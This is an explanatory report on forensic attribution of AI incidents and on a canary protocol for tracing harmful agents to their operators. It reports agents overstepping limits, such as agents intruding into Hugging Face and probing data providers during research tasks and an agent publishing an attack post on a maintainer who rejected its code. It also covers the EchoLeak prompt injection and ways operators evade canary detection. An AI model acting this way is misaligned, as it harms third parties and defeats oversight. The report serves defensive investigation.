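# Attributing AI incidents and attacks on AI infrastructure under uncertainty

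## What it means to attribute an AI incident

When someone damages an AI company's systems, copies its models or uses them against other people, investigators try to establish who or what was behind the incident. Security specialists call this work attribution. It can range from identifying the machine or account used to identifying the organisation or state responsible, and an investigator may identify the machine without ever identifying the state. Most of the vocabulary comes from decades of work on ordinary computer intrusions, in which a person had decided to break in. When an incident involves an AI system, it may be unclear whether any person decided to cause it.

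### Three kinds of incident

Sabotage is deliberate damage to an AI service or to the things it depends on, such as its data, its code or the computers it runs on. It can be hard to distinguish from an accident, because services also fail on their own. Lin's *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* divides attribution into two tasks, first separating malice from accident and then separating the party who set the event in motion from whoever only appears to have done so. In one of its examples, a spreadsheet vanishes from an office computer, and network records show that a supervisor's machine deleted it. The records are consistent with the supervisor having deleted it and forgotten, lying about it, having been tricked into deleting it, or having been impersonated by an intruder.

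Model theft takes two forms. A thief can copy a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Or a rival can use the service as a customer would, collect its answers in bulk and train another model on them, which is called distillation. Copying weights requires an intrusion or an insider, and both tend to leave traces inside the company. Distillation doesn't require a break-in, so the evidence is mostly in customer records and the behaviour of the resulting model.

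The remaining incidents are harmful actions by agents. An agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, such as a browser or a phone line, so that it can take actions as well as produce text. Its operator is the person or organisation that deploys it and holds the account it runs on. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) sorts the harm by the operator's intent. In one hypothetical example of unintentional harm, a company's agent is told to reduce cancellations, discovers that guilt-laden messages work and escalates to harassment. In another, an agent that monitors prices floods someone else's server with requests. Intentional harms include romance scams, large numbers of fake accounts and agents that probe other people's systems for a way in. The victim often cannot tell whether the harm was intended.

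The categories overlap. In July 2026, agents from the AI company OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which was both a harmful agent action and an attack on AI infrastructure.

### The traces, and how far to trust them

Many of the most capable agents use a model hosted by a company, called the model provider. The agent sends text to the provider over the internet, and the provider returns an answer and records the call in a log. Chocron and colleagues assume that the provider's log keeps each call's input, output, time, session and account for a limited time. Websites and internet companies also keep logs, which contain different information.

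Investigators search logs and whatever an intruder leaves behind for indicators, which are traces that can link an incident to an actor, such as an internet address, a stolen password or a piece of code. They also study tradecraft, meaning an attacker's usual methods, tools and targets. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity*, US government investigators start with the event, its tradecraft and any malicious software, then look for the infrastructure the attacker used, and combine both with analysis of the attacker's intent.

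Attackers can easily plant some of these traces as false flags, evidence meant to make someone else look responsible. In *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, Rid and Buchanan (2014) describe a campaign that the security firm CrowdStrike traced to Russia because the attackers had built most of their software during Russian working hours. They add that such patterns are easy to fake, but that investigators still use them to corroborate what they already suspect. The language of file names and the keyboard settings on an attacker's machine are also easy to fake.

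AI makes the problem worse. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that a script is less useful for telling Russian and Chinese attackers apart if both used the same AI to write it, and that an attacker could direct an AI to imitate someone else's style. The less a human takes part in an attack, the fewer clues tie that human to it. The paper says that even if an attack were fully automated, investigators could still use motive, the location and ownership of the infrastructure, and the communications of the leaders who ordered it. It also predicts that AI will help defenders by searching more data than people can. If this is right, style will become less useful for attribution while evidence about money, property and orders stays useful, and companies have much less of that evidence than states do.

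### Machine, account, person, state

Lin describes a scenario in which one incident could be attributed in several ways. Someone attacks a Defense Department computer in San Francisco. The traffic comes from a machine in Arkansas that belongs to Karen, who is 84 and knows nothing about it. George has taken over her machine from a computer in Greece. He is a Chinese citizen and a member of a Russian crime group. The group's head, Sergey, recently had dinner with a friend in Russia's security service, who mentioned that he was having trouble with some activity at a facility in San Francisco, but neither of them talked about hacking.

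According to Lin, "who is responsible?" can refer to a machine, the person who pressed the keys, or the party ultimately to blame. Identifying one does not establish the next. In Lin's example, technical evidence may lead to the computer in Greece, but someone else could have stolen George's login. Even if investigators establish that it was George, he may have acted for himself, for the gang or for a government. Lin thinks one could make a plausible case against Greece, China, the crime group or Russia, and that without an agreed convention the choice depends on policy and political judgement as well as on facts.

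When an incident involves a hosted model, the account in the provider's log is a further level of attribution between the machine and the person. Like the machine, the account doesn't identify anyone by itself, because it may belong to a company with hundreds of staff or to a customer whose password somebody has stolen. How far an investigator needs to trace the incident depends on the purpose. A provider can suspend an account without knowing who is behind it, but a prosecutor has to identify a person, and a government considering sanctions has to identify a state.

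For states, the highest level of attribution divides further. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) proposes three independent findings for an AI-initiated operation: whose system acted, who deployed it, and who commanded the deployment. The paper draws on the Tallinn Manual, a guide by legal scholars to how international law applies in cyberspace. The manual treats the mere fact that an operation came from government infrastructure as "usually insufficient evidence" against that government.

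Real attributions stop at different levels. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Google's threat intelligence group blamed "Russian-speaking hackers" for what it called the first fully automated AI cyberattack. That description gives the hackers' language but doesn't name a state. An attribution can also be more certain about the organisation responsible than about the individuals involved. In 2013, Lin recounts, the security firm Mandiant attributed a long espionage campaign to Unit 61398 of the Chinese army with high confidence, but remained unsure of the real names of the individual hackers it had profiled. Mandiant conceded one alternative, that another secret organisation with the same mission and similar resources had been operating right outside the unit's gates.

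### Attribution as a matter of degree

Rid and Buchanan treat attribution as a matter of degree, rather than a problem that investigators either solve or fail to solve, and divide the work into three layers. The technical layer concerns how the intrusion happened, which log files and code can often establish. The operational layer concerns what kind of operation it was and what sort of attacker could have mounted it, and analysts test competing hypotheses about this using political context as well as forensics. The strategic layer concerns who was responsible and why. Certainty tends to fall from the technical layer to the strategic one, and more technical detail does not restore it, since malicious code rarely reveals a motive. A wider range of sources does help. Rid and Buchanan credit the attribution of Moonlight Maze, a campaign against American military and research networks that came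 to light in 1998, to intercepted communications, human informants and old overhead images of suspect buildings, as well as digital evidence. They conclude that attribution "is what states make of it", since its quality also depends on the time and skill available, how careful the adversary was, and how much a government cares, which usually depends on the damage.

Most of this carries over to AI incidents, except that an AI agent can do harm that nobody chose. Rid and Buchanan allow that an intruder may cause damage by mistake, but in their cases somebody always chose to intrude, and the "why" in the strategic layer concerns their reasons.

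### Which model acted, and did anyone tell it to?

The model matters because it determines where the evidence is. If an agent ran on a hosted model, the provider has a log tied to an account. If the operator ran a freely downloadable model on private machines, no outside company saw the calls, and Chocron and colleagues say their tracing method does not cover that case. Victims often cannot tell which model was used. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) stated without qualification that an autonomous agent system had carried out the July intrusion, but said the model behind it was still unknown. Identifying the model does not identify its user, since one company may have built the model, a second may host it and a third may operate the agent.

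An operator may order an AI agent to carry out a particular attack, set a broad goal and leave the means to the agent, or give instructions somewhere in between. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a study of when civilians who launch AI-run cyber operations count as taking part in a war, lays out a five-level spectrum of how specifically the human set the goal. It finds that existing technical governance tools do not log how specific the goal was, so an investigator has to infer this or obtain the operator's instructions.

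When several agents work together, there may be no good answer to which one caused an incident. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes causal attribution (which agent caused the outcome) from principal attribution (who authorised the action). Causal attribution can fail because the record is incomplete, because nobody can identify the decisive step in a complete record, or because no step was decisive and the harm came from a combination of reasonable actions by many agents. Better records help with the first two problems. In the third case, according to the paper, the harm can be attributed only to the participating agents together.

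In a small case from February 2026, the account responsible was known but the identity of the person operating it was not. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the Python plotting library matplotlib, rejected a code contribution from an agent called MJ Rathbun. The agent's account then published a long post attacking him by name. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), Shambaugh's own investigation, reprinted by the AI Incident Database, easily identified the account because the agent's activity on the code-hosting site GitHub was public. The operator eventually came forward anonymously, reported switching between several models from several providers so that no single company had the full picture, and denied having ordered the post or read it in advance.

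Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent wrote the attack without direction, 20% that the operator directed or approved it, and 5% that a human had posed as an AI. As evidence of autonomy, he cited an unbroken 59-hour stretch of activity, long posts that appeared faster than a person could have researched them, and a personality file that told the agent not to back down. However, the operator could not be verified and could have invented the whole account, including the file. The 75% also doesn't settle who is to blame, because it includes both the possibility that the operator deliberately wrote a combative personality and the possibility that the agent edited its own file until it became combative. The odds are one victim's carefully argued judgement. He lacked access to the evidence that could have supported a firmer conclusion, chiefly the operator's messages to the agent and the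 providers' logs.

### Who attributes, and what each can see

Shambaugh's position is the usual one for a victim. Victims see what the agent did to them, along with source addresses, network traffic and the accounts it used. Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 attacker actions, but none of it pointed to a provider's customer. The provider sees every model call and the account that made it, but not the agent's tools or what happened in the outside world. Neither side can link the agent to a provider account from its own observations alone, which Chocron and colleagues call the observability gap.

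Security firms investigate at a victim's invitation or on their own initiative, and they compare each intrusion with others they have seen. Rid and Buchanan found in 2014 that companies, not governments, published the most useful and detailed attribution reports. Unlike security firms, governments can intercept communications, run informants and compel internet companies to hand over subscriber records. Rid and Buchanan think only states can attribute the most sophisticated operations with high certainty. Governments keep much of their evidence secret, so outsiders have to judge how far to trust their word.

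Outside researchers work from public records, and in 2026 they learned a surprising amount from them. In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) searched the public reports of a service that scans web addresses. They found agents that had tried to hack three data providers, apparently while working on ordinary research tasks. Based on shared targets, tactics and timing, they linked two of the attempts, against Data USA and an Australian government health institute, to a group of agents that OpenAI had already confirmed as its own. They did not claim a direct link for the third, against the University of New Mexico, and they were even less sure that similar traffic from November 2025 came from the same agents. In *Rogue Agents Investigation*, Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues (2026) at the security firm Asymmetric Security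 spent 48 hours investigating the same episode, also using public data. They found that agents had got into some staging environments, which are test copies of live websites. Because some records were erased or inaccessible, they could not rule out access to sensitive data.

Both investigations relied on OpenAI's own confirmation to identify the company. OpenAI was both the provider and the operator, so it held the best evidence and was also the party that evidence implicated. Chocron and colleagues assume that the provider is honest and treat a colluding provider as out of scope.

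## Securing the evidence

Before investigators can work out who was behind an incident, they have to save the traces, many of which disappear within hours or weeks. *Guidelines for Evidence Collection and Archiving* (Brezinski and Killalea, 2002) sets out the basic procedure for administrators of ordinary computer systems, and investigators still often follow it. The procedure needs some additions for AI systems, because more of the evidence is short-lived and other companies hold more of it.

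### The first hours

The first task is to stop the harm without destroying evidence. Brezinski and Killalea advise closing off outside routes for changing the system, but they warn against switching the machine off before collection is complete. Switching it off erases its memory, and an intruder may have altered the shutdown routine to destroy evidence. Disconnecting the machine from the network can also destroy evidence, because some malicious programs wipe it when they lose their connection.

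Agents make it harder to choose between containing an incident and preserving evidence. At a May 2026 workshop run by NIST, the US standards agency, Robert Saul of Amazon Web Services listed three options that responders may face: killing an agent mid-task, rolling a model back to an earlier version, or isolating a document store that other systems depend on. Killing the agent discards its working memory, and rolling the model back removes the version that investigators will want to test. If containment can wait a few minutes, responders should first save the agent's memory and the current version of the model.

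Next, investigators copy whatever will disappear soonest. On an ordinary computer they start with the processor and memory, continue with temporary files and the disk, and leave archives until last. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, propose an equivalent order for AI systems:

1. The memory of the AI chips, which holds the model's calculations in progress and which the next request may overwrite.
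2. The assembled context, meaning the full text that the model received for one request, including the operator's standing instructions and any documents the system retrieved.
3. Network traffic and tool calls in transit.
4. The main memory of the computer that runs the agent software.
5. Logs of requests and responses.
6. The store of documents from which the agent retrieves information.
7. Saved records of the agent's actions, and its memory files.
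8. The model's weights.
9. The training data and the records of how the developer built the model.

The first three usually survive only if someone was already capturing them. The last two are stable, but they usually stay with the developer, so the party that suffers the harm can rarely get the evidence that would best explain it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun have not yet tested their procedure on a body of real investigations, and the order won't fit every agent. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (Gruber and Hilgert, 2026) examines OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent that runs on its owner's computer. By default, its register of subagents, the helpers it starts for smaller tasks, keeps each entry for only about 60 minutes. OpenClaw also deletes runtime logs older than 24 hours when it starts up, so restarting the agent to stop the harm may erase them.

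Investigators then have to make timestamps from different systems comparable. Brezinski and Killalea tell them to record how much each system's clock differs from UTC, and to note whether each timestamp is in UTC or local time. This matters more when the evidence is spread over several companies. If a victim's clock runs four minutes fast, for example, a provider that searches its logs for the time the victim reported may find a different customer's calls.

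Finally, investigators should record who found each item, who held it and when it changed hands, since the people involved may have to testify about it years later. They make an exact copy of each disk and work on a second copy, because analysis changes the file access times. They can also compute a hash of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Document stores and agent memories keep changing, so the best anyone can do is take a dated snapshot of them.

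Evidence can be lost by restoring systems too quickly or by waiting too long to contact the provider. A company that reinstalls its systems within the hour restores its service but loses the contents of memory, temporary files and altered programs. Brezinski and Killalea noted in 2002 that reinstalling had become much easier while archiving evidence had not. If a company spends a month analysing its own logs before contacting anyone, the provider's logs may have expired, or the provider may have replaced the model. Brezinski and Killalea's rule is to collect first and analyse later. For hosted models, this means asking the provider on the first day to preserve its records, before anyone knows whether they matter.

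### Who holds the evidence

Providers publish how long they keep customers' data. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may include prompts and responses, for up to 30 days by default, and longer if the law requires it or if it needs them to protect someone from harm. Approved customers can have their content excluded from these logs. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* sets a 30-day limit for data sent through its API. Under Anthropic's *API and data retention*, as of November 2026, the company keeps no conversation content by default except for its most capable models, for which it requires 30 days' retention. It may keep content flagged by its safety systems for up to two years. If a customer uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's managed service, the cloud company holds the data, so investigators need to find out how the agent accessed the model to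 know which company to ask.

A provider that has kept no customer content may still have records of who paid. OpenAI, for example, classes account details, usage statistics and billing records separately from customer content. *FALC* (Staeves, Jaisinghani et al., 2026), a catalogue of the traces that AI systems leave at each stage of their development and use, notes that usage and billing logs may be the only evidence when investigators cannot reach the model. It suggests starting with ordinary material that established methods can analyse, such as contracts, audit results and version histories, and leaving the model until last. The access keys in an agent's configuration files can also link the agent to accounts at other services.

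| Holder | What its evidence shows | How long it usually lasts | How someone could fake it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | Source addresses, accounts used, what the agent changed | No standard period; depends on the victim's settings | An intruder who controls the machine can alter its logs, and the source address may belong to a hijacked computer |
| Cloud host | Who rented the machine and how they paid; for some hosted models, the prompts and responses | Data in temporary machines often goes when they expire; 30 days for content from Anthropic's most capable models | A customer can give false details or use a stolen account |
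| Model provider | Prompts, responses, times and the account | OpenAI: up to 30 days. Anthropic: at most 30 days, or up to two years if flagged. No content under zero retention, with some exceptions | A stolen key points to an innocent customer; the provider could edit its own log |
| Agent operator | Instructions, settings, memory files, tool calls and the full transcript | In OpenClaw, about an hour for subagent entries and a day for runtime logs; transcripts stay on disk | The operator can edit the files, or write a false instruction into them afterwards |
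| Third-party services | The requests, messages or purchases that reached them | Each service sets its own policy | A stolen login makes the activity look like someone else's |

A forger who controls one of these sources has trouble keeping it consistent with the others. Gruber and Hilgert give an example on a single machine, where a tool call that appears in OpenClaw's runtime log but not in the transcript may mean that someone tampered with the transcript. An investigator can also compare the operator's transcript with the provider's log, which the operator cannot edit, as long as both still exist.

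### Why rerunning the agent is not enough

With ordinary software, an investigator can often run a preserved copy and see it do the same thing again. Gruber and Hilgert tested the agent OpenClaw in a similar way, giving it a series of tasks on a virtual machine and comparing copies of the disk saved after each one. Even though they held constant everything they could control, the agent did not always behave the same way. When asked to set a reminder, for example, it sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes edited a file of periodic tasks.

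One paper identifies three causes of differences between an agent's runs. The model chooses its words partly at random, the context it receives changes as its memory files change, and outside services return different answers at different times. Configuration files and folder structures were the same in every run, but the agent's reasoning, tool choices and notes to itself varied. Failing to reproduce the harm is therefore weak evidence that the agent did not cause it, and the absence of an expected file is weak evidence that the agent did not carry out the task.

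With a hosted model, a fourth cause is that the provider may update or retire the model without notice. Investigators therefore have to save the exact model version, the settings that control randomness, the standing instructions, the available tools and their responses, and the memory files as they stood at the time. Dehghantanha and Homayoun want providers to supply a verifiable, timestamped record that ties each observed behaviour to the version and context that produced it, a capability they say the field still lacks. At the NIST workshop, Kyriakos Lambros of the security company Zenity argued that forensics on agents fails unless someone has captured such information before the incident.

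Dehghantanha and Homayoun illustrate the consequences with an invented case, in which a financial adviser's AI assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The provider, which has the weights and training data, traces the behaviour to corrupted training examples with high confidence. The advisory firm has only its own logs and can conclude with medium confidence that the retrieved documents were not the cause. The regulator has the outputs and a version name, and by the time it investigates, the provider has updated the model.

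Transcripts can also mislead investigators. An agent's written reasoning is incomplete evidence of what it was trying to do. Gruber and Hilgert found that the agent's files contain only the reasoning the provider chose to send, which for several leading models is a summary. Research they cite also shows that models' written reasoning often omits what influenced an answer. When OpenClaw's main agent gives a subagent a task, the subagent's transcript can label the instruction as coming from the user, so an investigator who had only that transcript could conclude that a person gave the order.

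### Which records test which cause

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) offers a way to decide which records are worth collecting. It adapts methods from aviation and other safety-critical fields, which treat an accident as the end of a chain of causes, and sorts the causes of agent incidents into three groups.

System factors are properties of the agent that stay the same from one use to the next: its training data and feedback, the training methods, its standing instructions, and the scaffolding, which is the code that connects the model to users and tools. Contextual factors are specific to one use, such as a vague task, a tool that is broken or has excessive permissions, or a web page that contains hidden instructions. Cognitive errors are the visible failures that result. For example, the agent may overlook or misunderstand something, choose badly,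 or carry out a sound choice incorrectly. Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" as a label for observable mistakes, without assuming that agents think as people do.

Investigators need different records for each group of factors. Scaffolding logs, system documentation, standing instructions and records of changes between versions help to test system factors. User prompts, retrieved content and information about the tools help to test contextual factors. The model's reasoning, its actions and their timestamps are relevant to all three groups. Ezell and colleagues recommend that an incident report include the exact version, the non-sensitive settings, basic information about the tools and a redacted log. Developers should keep the complete logs and the more sensitive documentation, and give them to investigators on request.

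They apply this to EchoLeak, a vulnerability that researchers found in Microsoft's 365 Copilot assistant in 2025. A malicious email containing hidden instructions could make Copilot disclose confidential data. The public record establishes the contextual factor, the email, and indicates that the scaffolding failed to filter it. But outsiders cannot tell whether Copilot mistook the instructions for the user's or recognised them as foreign and followed them anyway. They would need the activity logs and the model's reasoning to answer that, and the change records to judge Microsoft's fix.

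The framework is designed to prevent repeat incidents, which limits its use for attribution. It lists deliberately poisoned training data alongside false or incomplete data, so a finding that training data caused an incident does not establish whether anyone intended it. The framework also depends on companies volunteering their logs where no law requires them to.

### Preparing before the incident

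Forensic readiness is the security term for arranging in advance to have the evidence an investigation will need. *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) gives a detailed design for systems in which several agents work together, starting from the premise that the suspects produce the record. An agent may write misleading explanations because it expects someone to read them, and the company that runs the logging may have a reason to omit entries.

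Before the system starts work, its deployer would sign and publish a readiness profile that lists what it will record and for how long. Investigators could then distinguish evidence that nobody arranged to collect from evidence that has gone missing. Recorders outside the agents' control would capture model calls, tool calls, messages between agents, memory writes and task delegations. Each recorder would number its entries and include a hash of the previous entry in each one. Altering an entry would break the chain of hashes, and deleting one would leave a gap in the numbers.

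After an incident, investigators would rerun the recorded events many times, using the saved model version, settings and tool responses, and remove one agent or action at a time to see whether the harm still occurs. This test has a known weakness. If two agents would each have deleted a database had the other not done so, removing either one changes nothing, and both look innocent. Sardianos and colleagues warn that someone could exploit this deliberately by spreading an act over interchangeable agents, which they name attribution laundering. To detect it, they compare the effect of removing all the agents with the sum of the effects of removing each one:

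$$\rho = \frac{v(A) - \sum_{a} v(\{a\})}{v(A)}$$

Here $v$ is the fall in the probability of harm when the investigators remove the agents in brackets, and $A$ is the whole group. In the database example, removing one agent has no effect and removing both prevents the harm, so $\rho$ is 1. If instead one agent writes the destructive command and the other has to run it, removing either prevents the harm and $\rho$ is (1 − 2)/1, or −1. A value near 1 means the combination caused the harm and no single agent was decisive.

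The design also limits what investigators may claim. An account based on an unprotected log (E0) can only suggest hypotheses. A sealed log with proof of completeness (E1) supports a description of what the system recorded. A claim about causation also needs reruns (E2), and naming the person or organisation responsible needs independent recorders run by separate parties (E3). Without sealed recording, nothing rises above E0, however careful the later work. By that standard, Shambaugh's 75% estimate about the agent that attacked him would be a hypothesis.

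Sardianos and colleagues describe HANSARD as "an architecture, not a system" and report no experiments, so there are no results on whether it catches a dishonest agent or what it would cost to run. They consider the validity of the reruns the largest gap. If a provider changes a hosted model without notice, a rerun may provide no evidence about the original run, in which case they would withhold the causal tier. Their warning signs may also raise false alarms, because engineers often install interchangeable agents simply to keep a service available. Numbered entries reveal omissions only in the channels that the recorders cover.

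### Keeping logs and protecting users

Investigators would like logs to be kept for years. The EU's AI Act sets a six-month minimum for some systems, which Sardianos and colleagues consider short given how long intruders can go unnoticed and how long lawsuits take. Some methods of tracing an agent also require the provider to search its logs for a canary, a distinctive signal that the victim planted for the agent to read, so they can't work once the logs are gone.

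The same logs contain people's private conversations and companies' secrets. Brezinski and Killalea already told administrators to respect privacy rules and not to expose the evidence they collected to people who would not normally see it. To protect this information, some businesses insist on zero retention, which means the provider stores no prompts or responses after answering. Investigators then have much less evidence of what those customers' agents did.

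Anthropic restricted that option in June 2026. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some misuse, such as a state's espionage campaign, becomes visible only across many requests, so the company keeps prompts and outputs from its most capable models for 30 days. By default no employee can read them. A small group of approved reviewers can look at flagged material, and a tamper-proof log records each access. Business customers objected, and CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reported that the company had backed down. But Anthropic's documentation, which also covers the later Fable 5.2, still requires 30-day retention unless the company expressly authorises an exception.

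Some approaches compromise between preserving evidence and protecting privacy. OpenAI can keep some customers' content in encrypted logs that staff may not read unless the law requires it. This allows automatic detection of misuse, but a victim who wants to know which customer was responsible may need a legal order. Ezell and colleagues propose setting retention periods by risk, with longer periods for agents that handle money or have access to users' accounts, and strict limits on who qualifies for zero retention. Sardianos and colleagues propose deleting the content after a while but keeping its hashes for years, since hashes take little space and reveal none of the text. The hashes can confirm that a surviving copy is genuine, but they cannot restore a log that everyone has deleted.

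## Tracing a harmful agent to its operator

The victim of a harmful agent can see what the agent did, and the provider can see the account behind it, but neither can connect the two alone. The provider handles millions of calls a day and can't pick out the agent's calls unless someone tells it what to look for.

Investigators can already trace an agent to its operator by combining platform records, payment trails and court orders. Chocron and colleagues accept that this works for single incidents, but object that each case takes a fresh investigation across several organisations, while agents can cause incidents faster than people can investigate them. In the Hugging Face intrusion, for instance, the link to OpenAI emerged only when the two companies' separate investigations came together. Chocron and colleagues propose a faster method, in which investigators plant a canary where the agent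 will read it and the provider then searches its log for the canary.

### The canary protocol

The protocol involves the victim, the agent, its operator, the provider and an authority. The authority, such as a police force or a platform's abuse team, makes requests on behalf of victims. Providers would accept requests only from authorities they can authenticate, and would limit and record those requests, because stalkers and business rivals may also want to search other people's conversations.

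A trace has four steps:

1. The victim reports the agent, and the authority works out what the agent reads, such as replies to its messages or pages on a website.
2. The authority plants a canary in that material and records when the agent reads it.
3. The authority sends the canary and a narrow time window to every participating provider.
4. Each provider searches the inputs of the sessions active in that window and ranks the ones that match. It can then warn or suspend the customer, or pass the result to the authority.

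Searching a provider's logs for text the agent read at the victim's end can identify the account behind it, because even an operator who controls everything else about an agent has to send the model the text it needs to act on. That text therefore tends to appear in the provider's log next to an account. The search's time window has to allow for queues and for clocks that disagree, but keeping it narrow reduces computation, which depends on how many sessions were active at that time rather than on the size of the whole log. The search stays inside the provider, so the authority never sees unrelated customers' conversations.

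If the agent accepts messages or calls, the authority can plant a canary by replying. If the agent chooses its own targets, the authority has to guess where it will go next. The agent may keep returning to one person, work through a company's staff list or favour a certain kind of organisation. The authority plants canaries in the likely places, with a tripwire that records when something reads them. A wrong guess wastes effort but incriminates nobody, since no provider will find a canary that no agent read.

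### Exact-text canaries

The simplest canary is a distinctive string, such as the reference code RMA-7T4Q19 in a support message or an unusual filename. Chocron and colleagues also count as a canary any stretch of the agent's input long enough to be unique within the window. A victim that kept exact copies of what its systems sent to the agent could therefore search for that text, even though nobody planted it as a canary, as long as the provider still has the log.

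The code has to be long enough that it won't appear in somebody else's call by coincidence. If a provider searches $N$ calls, each holding $c$ random codes of $L$ letters and digits, the expected number of chance matches is

$$\frac{N \times c}{36^{L}}$$

The variable part of the code above, 7T4Q19, has six characters, so there are 36⁶, or about 2.18 billion, possible codes. A search of 10 million calls that each contain one random code would produce about 0.005 chance matches on average, so roughly one search in 220 would turn up an innocent customer. With a four-character code, the same search would produce about six chance matches. Agents often send the model long documents full of order numbers and other identifiers. If each call contained 100 codes, the six-character search would produce about 0.46 chance matches, which is too many to support an accusation. A ten-character code would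 reduce that to less than one in a million.

The calculation covers only coincidental matches. An innocent account will also match if it is used to process the same text, for example when a worker at the victim's support desk pastes the conversation into a chatbot to ask for advice, or when a search engine's AI summarises the marked page. The authority can reduce this risk by using each code in only one place. The provider should also check whether the rest of the matching session fits the incident.

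### Canaries carried by meaning

Exact text is easily altered. A phone agent may mishear a code, a browsing agent may summarise the page, and an agent with a long history may replace old messages with summaries. A malicious operator can also use software to reword everything before it reaches the model. For these cases, Chocron and colleagues use semantic canaries, which are properties of the content that survive rewording, such as a caller's mood, a habit of speech or the purpose of a web page.

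Many callers are angry, so a single property like this can't identify anyone. The authority instead picks a secret combination of $k$ properties at random from a list of $n$ that all occur fairly often in ordinary traffic, and works them into what the agent reads. The provider runs a small classifier over each session in the window and reports a match if it finds at least $m$ of the $k$. Choosing five properties from a list of 30 gives 142,506 possible combinations.

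The operator may know the whole list of properties without knowing which ones are in the secret draw. To discard every marked session, the operator has to discard any session that shows $m$ properties from the whole list, including many ordinary sessions, while the provider looks only for $m$ properties from the draw. Chocron and colleagues also choose properties the agent needs for its task, so removing them should make the agent worse at its job.

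### What the experiments found

Chocron and colleagues tested the protocol in three settings. For conversation agents, they used a small language model to write 200,000 twelve-turn conversations and had user turns rewritten to carry canaries. For web-scraping agents, they planted canaries in real web pages from a sample of 10,000 and compared them with about 200,000 unmarked pages. For hacking agents, they built fifteen practice websites, each with a hidden "flag" for the agent to find, and planted canaries in the sites' responses.

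Exact-text canaries worked almost perfectly when nobody tried to evade them. The search recovered every reference code from the conversations and every random identifier from the hacking sessions. On web pages, results depended on whether the canary survived the agent's processing. The most durable visible canaries reached the model more than 60% of the time, even when another language model had first condensed the page.

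Semantic canaries can withstand some evasion, but they also match innocent sessions. The table gives the results for draws of five properties.

| Setting and matching rule | Marked sessions found, no evasion | Found after general rewording | Found after rewriting aimed at the known list | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages, 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
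| Conversations, 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking sessions, 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

The last column matters most for attribution. If 100,000 conversations were active during the window, a 1.5% rate would produce about 1,500 innocent matches alongside the right one. A stricter rule, requiring six of the nine properties, found 79.0% of marked conversations and wrongly matched 0.20% of unmarked ones, which would still leave about 200 innocent matches. Chocron and colleagues describe the output as a ranked list for the provider's abuse team to review, and at these rates it can't be more than that. The authority could repeat the exercise with a fresh draw and look for accounts that appear in both lists. That would shorten the list a great deal, though less than if the two matches were independent, because a customer whose ordinary traffic matches once is more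 likely than others to match again.

It is less clear whether evasion makes the agent much less useful to its operator. With nine planted properties, rewriting aimed at the list reduced recovery from 100% to 84.7%, doubled the length of the messages and lost more than a quarter of the names and numbers in them. But the drop to 19.2% in the table happened at a different setting, and Chocron and colleagues say they have not shown that evasion does the same damage there. The hacking agent's success rate also fell under targeted rewriting, from 39% to 17% with six properties and from 31% to 9% with seven, but these figures are noisy. When canaries were planted without any evasion, success rates ranged from 21% to 50%, against a baseline of 46%, and some conditions had only 28 sessions.

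An operator could also discard every suspicious session, which would have meant losing 84.0% of ordinary conversations, 45.9% of web pages and 42.7% of hacking sessions. A scammer who can contact people for almost nothing might accept losing most of them, but an intruder who needs one particular company's files probably could not.

The tests may also overstate how well detection works in practice. The conversations were synthetic. The marked web pages and hacking sessions were longer than the unmarked ones, so the classifier may have benefited from the extra text. The false-match rate for hacking sessions comes from only 150 unmarked sessions, so a single false match adds about 0.7 percentage points.

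Chocron and colleagues timed exact-text searches over 2,000 to 13,000 sessions. Search time grew in proportion to the number of sessions, and searching the word fragments that providers already store took about half as long as searching letter by letter. A large provider may have far more than 13,000 sessions active at once, but it can split the search over many machines. They did not time the classifiers for semantic canaries, which need more computation because they have to read every session in the window.

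### Where the trace can stop

The method needs an authority that can put text in front of the agent, a provider that searches honestly, and a model that runs on a provider's servers. Any of these can be missing. If the agent has stopped running, the authority cannot plant a canary and has to rely on text the agent has already read. A provider that is also the operator has a reason to report no match. A provider that does not take part in the scheme, or does not store content, will return no match even if its customer ran the agent, so the lack of a match does not rule anyone out.

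Even when investigators trace an agent to an account, someone other than its owner may be using it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers misuse the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters who used one stolen access key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, using software that mixed its calls with those of the keys' owners. In such cases the billing record identifies the victim of the theft. The provider may be able to separate the two users by network address, working hours and subject matter, and should treat the account holder as a possible victim until it has tried.

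An operator is harder to trace if they bought access through a reseller. Some proxy services open thousands of accounts under false identities and sell access through them, so the provider's log shows only the reseller's account. Only the reseller's records, if it keeps any, could show which customer sent the request, and a fraudulent reseller is unlikely to hand them over.

### Did anyone order it?

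Once investigators have found the operator, they still need to know whether the operator wanted the agent to do what it did. Gruber and Hilgert, in their study of the agent OpenClaw, sort each action into one of four categories: directly instructed by the user, inferred by the agent from an ambiguous instruction, started by the agent on its own, or impossible to classify from the evidence.

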